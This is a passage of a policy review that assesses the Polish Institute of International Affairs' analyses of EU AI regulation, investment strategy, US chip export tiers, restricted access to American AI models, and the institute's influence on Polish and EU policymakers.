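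The evidence that European companies lose out is mixed. The Delors Centre agrees with Wójtowicz that firms that prepared early may have spent money on compliance and now face more costs. More changes may follow, as the European Parliament's research service (EPRS 2026) describes the current package as a first step before a wider review of the EU's digital laws.

But the rules were already hard to predict. Wójtowicz says European companies have lost the advantage of being certified as meeting the highest standards, though most of those standards were not ready. The final dates are also firmer than the Commission wanted. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the Commission's draft tied the start of the duties to a later decision on whether standards were available. Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates.

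Industry mostly wanted the EU to go further. The Commission started from the 2024 report on competitiveness by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, and concluded from it that compliance cost European companies too much. The president of EAIF called the draft Omnibus a "promising proposal". In *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, Stan (2026) describes Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, many of which found the EU's whole simplification programme too slow and complicated. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the changes to the AI Act largely cosmetic and says the excessive demands on high-risk systems remain.

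Wójtowicz had given more weight to the drawbacks of regulation in a February 2026 PISM Policy Paper on the EU's AI strategy. *A Br(AI)ghter Future for the EU?* (Wójtowicz 2026) says that American companies, with fewer rules to follow, can develop products "faster and more cheaply" and then sell them in Europe. Four months later, in her Bulletin issue, she presented that concern as the Commission's view and argued that deregulation would not make Europe more competitive.

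The two positions are compatible, because strict rules can be expensive and so can changing them at the last minute. Kolarz and Szydłowski had also noted that the law would bind foreign providers in the EU market, which reduces the American advantage if the EU enforces the rules equally. Still, the June issue does not mention the drawback its author saw in keeping the Act strict.

### The effect outside Europe

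Wójtowicz's conclusion about the Brussels effect is plausible, because a government considering copying the AI Act now has a reason to wait and see whether the EU applies it. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), an analysis by a network of digital rights groups, also concludes that the amendment damages the EU's credibility. Both arguments require only that other countries doubt the EU's commitment, not that the whole Act collapses.

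The EU institutions disagree with Wójtowicz. In its press release *AI Act* (2026), the European Parliament stresses that the main provisions and the risk-based approach survive. This is broadly true of the text. A law that companies could not comply with would also have been a poor model for other countries. Wójtowicz names no country that has dropped or weakened a planned AI law because of the Omnibus, so her claim is still a forecast.

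### Legal errors in the June issue

Several of Wójtowicz's statements about the law do not match the adopted text.

| Wójtowicz's statement | What the law provides |
|---|---|
| The Omnibus weakened the AI Act "even before entering into force". | The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most high-risk duties had not yet started to apply. |
| Systems with transparency and labelling duties have until 2 December 2026. | The extra time covered only the duty to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems on the market before 2 August 2026. |
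| High-risk systems once had to be free of bias, and now providers only have to limit it. | Providers already had to look for bias and take steps against it. The Omnibus leaves that duty unchanged. |
| A commitment to promote AI literacy replaces the duty that digital platforms had. | The duty covered all providers and deployers of AI, and still does. They must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee a particular level. |
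| Wider use of sensitive data to detect bias conflicts with the GDPR. | The Omnibus relies on a GDPR exception for substantial public interest. It allows such use only where strictly necessary and with safeguards. |

The mistake about entry into force is relatively minor, because EU laws often enter into force long before all their duties apply, and Wójtowicz correctly says in her conclusions that key provisions "had not yet begun to apply". The error about bias is more serious because she uses it to argue that the Omnibus reduced providers' liability. Her concern about the GDPR may yet prove right if a court rejects the exception, but the conflict is less clear than she suggests.

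Most of the errors make the Omnibus look like a bigger retreat than it was. They may not much mislead officials who use the issue for its general argument, but anyone who needs to know a company's obligations should check the regulation.

### Artificial general intelligence and the EU's spending

The EU also has an investment strategy for AI, the AI Continent Action Plan, which the Commission announced in April 2025. It includes large computing centres called AI factories and gigafactories. PISM's Bulletin issue *European Commission Announces Action Plan for an "AI Continent"* (2025), published the same month, judged the plan unlikely to make the EU more competitive because it mostly built on earlier initiatives.

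Wójtowicz's Policy Paper develops this criticism. She argues that the EU is copying an American strategy of building ever more computing power in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). She defines AGI as AI that can perform a variety of real-world tasks about as well as a human. She gives two main reasons against this strategy.

American AI companies attracted about $486 billion in private capital between 2013 and 2023, while companies in the EU attracted $76 billion. European industry has paid on average 50% more for electricity than American industry over the last decade. The chips for the new centres would come mostly from Taiwan.

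The other reason is technical: Wójtowicz says that AGI exists only in theory and that present methods will not produce it. She cites a 2025 survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. Her own conclusion is much firmer, because she states as fact that current machine learning methods "are insufficient", while the researchers judged only how likely they were to succeed.

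She also wrote that existing models could not reason independently or adapt flexibly to completely new situations, which is too sweeping. In 2026 tests of cyberattack ability by the American and British government institutes, leading American models averaged 76.2%. One of the tests was to turn a known software flaw into a complete working attack, which is hard to explain as mere repetition of learned patterns. However, the tests cover only one field and do not settle whether models can cope with completely new situations.

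Her conclusion also goes further than the survey question, which was about scaling up current approaches. Even if the majority is right, developers could still make progress by changing their methods. General models can also become much more useful without reaching AGI, and an EU strategy should not assume that they are about to stop improving.

### Does the advice still hold?

Wójtowicz recommends that the EU focus on specialised models trained on carefully checked data, give each AI factory a clear field, and spend at least 30% of InvestAI, the EU's AI investment programme, on uses in particular sectors.

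The case for specialised models is weaker if general ones keep improving, because a general model may overtake a narrow one that a European company has built from scratch. The small, energy-efficient systems Wójtowicz has in mind for particular sectors could still be cheaper to run.

The case for spending on the use of AI in particular sectors does not depend on whether AGI is possible. Hospitals and factories need good data, trained staff and suitable software whether they use a specialised European model or a general American one. Draghi's report also recommended wider use of AI in strategic sectors. Wójtowicz cites a study of 13 AI factories by the think tank Interface, which found that nine focused on at least five sectors, often with little connection to local industry. Both the broad focus and the weak local ties would be problems under almost any forecast of AI progress.

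Wójtowicz's practical argument against a race with the United States also still holds, because better general models do not give the EU more capital or cheaper electricity. But they do increase the disadvantages of staying out of the race. If the best general models become essential to the economy, the EU will need reliable access to them and enough computing power to run them, so some of the data centres she questions could be useful even if Europe never trains a leading model.

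Wójtowicz does not explain why 30% is the right target. InvestAI is meant to raise €200 billion, €50 billion of it public and €150 billion private. Her target comes to about €60 billion, more than the public share, so the EU could not reach it without persuading private investors to follow the same priorities. She also proposes adding sectors to the Commission's list of ten, but the list already covers four of her six examples: healthcare, industry, energy and defence.

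## Poland's position as an ally, and the use of the analyses by policymakers

PISM's analysts write for a country that relies on the United States for defence, chips and AI models. They want Poland to remain an ally that Washington trusts, but also want Poland and the EU to depend less on Washington's decisions. Until 2022 they mostly treated these aims as compatible. That became harder in January 2025, when the United States put Poland among the countries that could buy only a limited number of advanced chips.

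### Keeping up with American forces

The earliest of these texts is *Rywalizacja amerykańsko-chińska w zakresie sztucznej inteligencji* (Dąbrowski, 2019), a Polish-language Bulletin issue from June 2019. Dąbrowski expected AI to improve drones, missile defence and reconnaissance, and to speed up logistics and command decisions. If American forces adopted AI much faster than European ones, NATO's European members might within a few years be unable to operate alongside them. Washington would then have more reason to doubt that Europeans could support its operations, and the old dispute over who pays for NATO's defence would get worse.

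Dąbrowski also warned about Chinese suppliers. He thought the contest over AI would resemble the one over 5G mobile networks. China would encourage European countries to adopt AI built to Chinese standards, which could give a foreign state access to critical infrastructure. The United States would try to prevent this. He advised allies to assume that future American administrations would be wary of closer cooperation with countries that used a lot of Chinese AI.

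He advised supporting areas of AI in which European companies could find a niche. The EU could invest in them through PESCO, its framework for joint defence projects among willing member states. He did not estimate the cost or give an example of a NATO operation that had already suffered from the gap, so his military warning is hard to test. Later evidence gives more support to his warning about suppliers. In her February 2026 Policy Paper, Wójtowicz reports that the US government openly presses its allies to limit technological cooperation with China and to accept American cloud providers.

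The fullest account of NATO's own policy is *NATO Augments Its Technology Policy* (2022), by Izabela Albrycht and Wojciech Lorenz, a paper in PISM's Strategic File series that is longer than a Bulletin. NATO plans to defend a threatened member by sending troops there, and Russia has weapons designed to keep those troops out, so whether help arrives depends partly on technology. Albrycht and Lorenz conclude that the less advanced countries that most need such help, including Poland, gain most from a common NATO technology policy.

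They also thought that stronger European forces would depend less on the United States and make NATO more valuable to it. But they warned that countries keen on the EU's technological sovereignty might not want to share new inventions with NATO. For Poland they recommended a separate technology strategy, a government representative for new military technologies, and plans for the country's first civil-military accelerator, a programme that helps start-ups develop products for civilian and military markets.

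### Poland in the second tier

Poland is a close military ally of the United States, but it did not get the same access to American chips as some other allies. The AI Diffusion Framework, which the outgoing Biden administration announced in January 2025, sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen countries, ten of them in the EU, were in the first tier and could buy advanced chips without limit. Poland and the other 16 EU members were in the second tier, along with most of the world, and could buy only limited amounts. About 20 countries, including China and Russia, were in the third tier and could buy none.

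Wójtowicz and Zaręba (2025), in *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, a Spotlight of 17 January, explained what this meant:

- A second-tier country could import about 50,000 GPUs of the class of Nvidia's H100 between 2025 and 2027, or about 100,000 if it signed a technology security agreement with the United States.
- Orders of up to 1,700 GPUs by a single buyer did not count towards the limit.
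- A company could apply for a certificate to buy about 320,000 GPUs outside the national limit.
- Companies from first-tier countries could put no more than 25% of their computing capacity in second-tier countries, and no more than 7% in any one of them.

PISM expected little harm in the short term. Poland had about 5,000 advanced GPUs, mainly in universities and research centres, which was a tenth of the 50,000 limit. This comparison is loose, because the limit applied to new imports and the 5,000 chips were already in Poland. The full 50,000 would probably be enough to train an effective generative model, and the rule would take full effect only after 120 days.

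In the long term, 50,000 chips would not be enough for private companies to build leading AI models, so Poland might have to import them. The cap on foreign companies' capacity would also discourage them from building data centres in Poland. According to the PISM Bulletin, this could endanger the government's digital strategy for 2035.

Radosław Sikorski, the foreign minister, was less worried. The Polish Press Agency report *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland* quotes him as calling the affair "a storm in a teacup" and saying that the quota was five times what Poland needed. That may have been true at the time, but the government also wanted one of the AI gigafactories that the EU plans to build. According to Wójtowicz's Policy Paper, each would have the power of about 100,000 advanced chips, twice Poland's basic quota. A single gigafactory would have exceeded the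 quota unless its operator obtained a certificate, so the long-term concern raised in the Spotlight was reasonable.

Part of the Polish anger was about status. In Small Wars Journal's *Chipping Away a Long-Standing Alliance* (2025), Ian Murphy and Marceli Hązła blame the dispute on a rushed and badly explained announcement, and argue that Poland did not object to keeping technology from China. They quote a start-up founder who said it might be the greatest betrayal by an ally since the Second World War. Wójtowicz and Zaręba were much calmer, though they too thought that dividing the EU into two tiers would damage American credibility and conflicted with the common market.

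The Spotlight advised Poland and the EU to negotiate with the incoming Trump administration, using Poland's EU presidency and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. It also suggested that they work with American critics of the rule, such as Nvidia, and that the second-tier EU members campaign together to join the first tier. These steps would have given Poland a better place in the American system without making it less dependent on that system.

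The US Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was dropping the rule, two days before it was due to take effect. AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* attributes the decision to complaints from the technology industry and other countries. The Spotlight had recommended pressure from both groups. Because the limits never took effect, the forecast of long-term harm was never properly tested.

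### Losing access to AI models

In June 2026 the dependence on Washington extended from chips to AI models. The Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to block all foreigners, including EU companies, from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. Wójtowicz (2026) discussed the plan a week later in a Polish-language Spotlight, *Unijny plan działania w zakresie cyberbezpieczeństwa i AI*.

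Wójtowicz argued that the American order had exposed a weakness in Europe's cyber defences, which rely on models that another government can cut off. She thought the Commission had identified the right problem but proposed little to solve it. The plan creates no new legal duties. It offers computing power from European AI factories to train cybersecurity models but doesn't specify which factories, and most of them are meant for general-purpose models. It also promises a way to test models for cyber risks but includes no procedure for dealing with one that fails.

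She also criticised the plan for not explaining how European companies would get secure access to American models. The cybersecurity news site The Record reports that the Commission and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, are to draft a "European Blueprint" for such access by the end of 2026. But the EU still has no obvious way to make an American company or the US government cooperate. According to the plan itself, access depends on "provider-specific and often non-European decisions".

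The Spotlight omits the important fact that the United States had already lifted the controls and ENISA had gained limited access by the time the Commission presented its plan, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for Euronews. Anyone relying on the Spotlight alone could think that EU companies were still cut off a week later. The return of access does not refute Wójtowicz's argument, since Washington could withdraw it again, but it means that Europe's problem was unreliable access rather than a lasting ban.

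There were causes for concern besides American policy. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission announces new action plan to confront cybersecurity challenges* traces the pressure for a European strategy to Anthropic's launch of the first Mythos model in April, before the Commerce Department's order. Developers can also decide who may use their most capable models, so a friendlier administration in Washington would solve only part of the problem.

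### Alliance and technological autonomy

Technological autonomy is the ability of a state or the EU to obtain and run key technology without another power's consent. Wójtowicz's Policy Paper has three recommendations that would give Poland more of it:

- Poland should start a joint AI strategy for Central and Eastern Europe, covering energy, cybersecurity, industrial production, healthcare and public administration.
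- It should invest in specialised Polish models, for example for public administration, building on the existing models Bielik and PLLuM.
- The planned Polish gigafactory should have a clear specialisation, particularly in cybersecurity.

The regional strategy is the most ambitious of these and the least developed. Wójtowicz points out that the region has many IT specialists but too little money for AI, and that by working together its countries could avoid duplicating investments and compete better for EU funds. But she also lists Poland among the member states that rely heavily on EU funds for AI investment, so it has little money to lead with. Its neighbours may prefer to compete with Poland for the same funds. She does not discuss what they would gain from Polish leadership or whether any of them want it.

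Her advice on Polish models is more practical. A government that holds a copy of a model can keep using it whatever Washington decides. In February 2025, the digital ministry released PLLuM, which six Polish research institutions developed. The ministry plans to use it for an assistant in mObywatel, the government's mobile app. Such a model can be useful for answering questions about public services even if it doesn't match the best American models. But it still runs on imported chips and would be a poor substitute for Mythos in cyber defence.

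Chinese open-weight models offer another way to gain independence, and they are more capable. A Polish agency could download one and run it without anyone's permission. But Dąbrowski warned that an ally doing this might lose Washington's trust, and using the model could also bring security risks. The Policy Paper's recommendations omit this option, although it shows the conflict between alliance and autonomy more clearly than the options they include.

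Poland can probably have both the alliance and limited autonomy. Washington has little reason to object to a Polish-language model for public offices, and it would benefit from better European defence technology. Conflict is more likely over measures that affect American companies' sales. The Policy Paper recommends that the EU require sensitive data to stay solely under European jurisdiction, because Microsoft representatives told a French Senate committee that they could not guarantee such data would never reach the US authorities. A strict version of this rule could shut American cloud providers out of valuable contracts.

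Wójtowicz also thinks that the AI packages Washington offers could tempt member states to make their own deals. Poland would be an obvious candidate, given how much its security depends on the United States. The Policy Paper does not advise Warsaw on what to do if it has to choose between such a deal and a common EU position, though this may be the most important question for a Polish official.

### The charge of a government line

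The June 2026 Bulletin on the Omnibus is still the best evidence that PISM's technology analysts can disagree with the government that funds them. But Wójtowicz aimed her criticism at the Commission, Washington and American technology companies, and did not examine the Polish government's reasons for favouring deregulation.

The other texts are closer to official policy. The January 2025 Spotlight's assessment of the chip limits matched the digital ministry's, and the Policy Paper supports Polish models and accepts, with conditions, the government's decision to build a gigafactory. This does not show that anyone told the analysts what to write. An independent analyst could easily have objected to Poland's place in the second tier, as President Andrzej Duda and the digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, both did despite coming from opposing political camps.

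PISM's yearbook of Polish foreign policy, *Rocznik Polskiej Polityki Zagranicznej 2024*, places the institute between politics and independent analysis and lists support for decision-makers and diplomats among its tasks. The profile of PISM on nonproliferation.eu uses almost the same words, so it is probably not an independent assessment.

On these texts, PISM's technology analysts are free to reject a policy that Warsaw supports, but they seldom criticise Warsaw directly.

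### Citation, agreement and influence

A PISM analysis has influenced policy only if policymakers acted differently because of it. A citation in an official document does not prove that, and neither does a government doing what the analysis recommended. The dispute over chip tiers shows why the order of events matters.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 January | The Biden administration announces the tiers, and the European Commission objects. |
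| 15 January | Polish officials ask Washington for an explanation, and a deputy foreign minister discusses the matter with the US ambassador. |
| 17 January | PISM publishes its Spotlight. |
| 13 May | The Commerce Department announces that it is dropping the rule. |

The Spotlight dates the American announcement and the Commission's objection to 15 January, two days after they happened. According to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025), the Polish government had complained publicly and obtained an American promise of consultations by 15 January. PISM's published advice to negotiate therefore came too late to have caused these first steps.

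The ministry had also made the Spotlight's main argument before PISM did. In a radio interview reported by the English-language news site Notes from Poland, Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said that Poland used less than 10% of the new limit. He thought the rule would not stop AI development that year or the next but would be a problem in the long term. PISM may have taken the argument from him, or both may have relied on the same figures. The analysts may also have briefed officials privately, but there is no public evidence of this.

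Several politicians claimed credit when the US changed its chip export policy in May. Sikorski mentioned his conversation with Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, while Gawkowski pointed to months of lobbying by the Polish government. Others credited a meeting between Trump and Karol Nawrocki, then a candidate for the Polish presidency. In Polish Radio's *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025), the station's Washington correspondent rejected the claim about Nawrocki, citing an April Reuters report that Trump saw chip policy as a bargaining tool in trade talks. None of these accounts mentions PISM, and neither does Murphy and Hązła's article, which quotes four Polish politicians, a computer scientist and a start-up founder.

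In 2022, Albrycht and Lorenz recommended planning a civil-military accelerator. Poland Insight's *NATO DIANA Innovation Accelerator Launches in Kraków* (2026) reports that one opened on 22 January 2026, under the NATO programme they had described. NATO DIANA, the body that runs the programme, lists the Polish defence ministry among the site's supporters. Poland therefore did something very close to what they had recommended. But NATO had already decided to build a network of accelerators when they wrote. Albrycht was also a member of NATO's advisory group on new technologies, which gave her a more direct way to promote the idea than a PISM paper.

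On AI and cybersecurity, politicians again spoke first. Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives* describes a debate on 19 May 2026 in which Michał Wawrykiewicz, a Polish member of the European Parliament, called for a European strategy on AI-powered cyber threats. Wójtowicz's Spotlight appeared two months later.

Citations are also hard to find. The European Parliament's research service publishes reading lists of think-tank work. Its February 2020 list on AI, Grajewski (2020), in *Artificial intelligence [What Think Tanks are thinking]*, includes no PISM title, although Dąbrowski's issue had come out eight months earlier. Grajewski's June 2023 edition includes none either. These lists are weak evidence, because they are selective and contain mostly English-language work.

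The closest evidence on whether the Polish parliament uses PISM's analyses is *Artificial Intelligence as an Instrument of Governance in Poland* (2025), a study of what experts told Sejm subcommittees about AI between 2020 and 2024. None of its 31 references is a PISM analysis, but the reference list does not show what members of parliament read or which experts they heard.

There is better evidence that PISM's analysts have access to policymakers. In June 2025 Wnukowski and several colleagues spoke in Brussels alongside Michał Szczerba, another Polish member of the European Parliament, according to the European Policy Centre's announcement, *EU's quest for security* (2025). The event was about Poland's EU presidency and European security, so it provides little evidence about whether policymakers use the analysts' work on AI.

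Some of PISM's influence may never appear in public documents, because ministers can ask the institute for analyses directly. Sejm committee transcripts, ministry papers and Commission staff documents would be better places to look for citations than reading lists. So would the monthly review of think-tank papers that the Council Library publishes on its *Library blog* for EU member governments. The dates of any citations would still need checking, since officials often cite analyses that support a decision they have already made.
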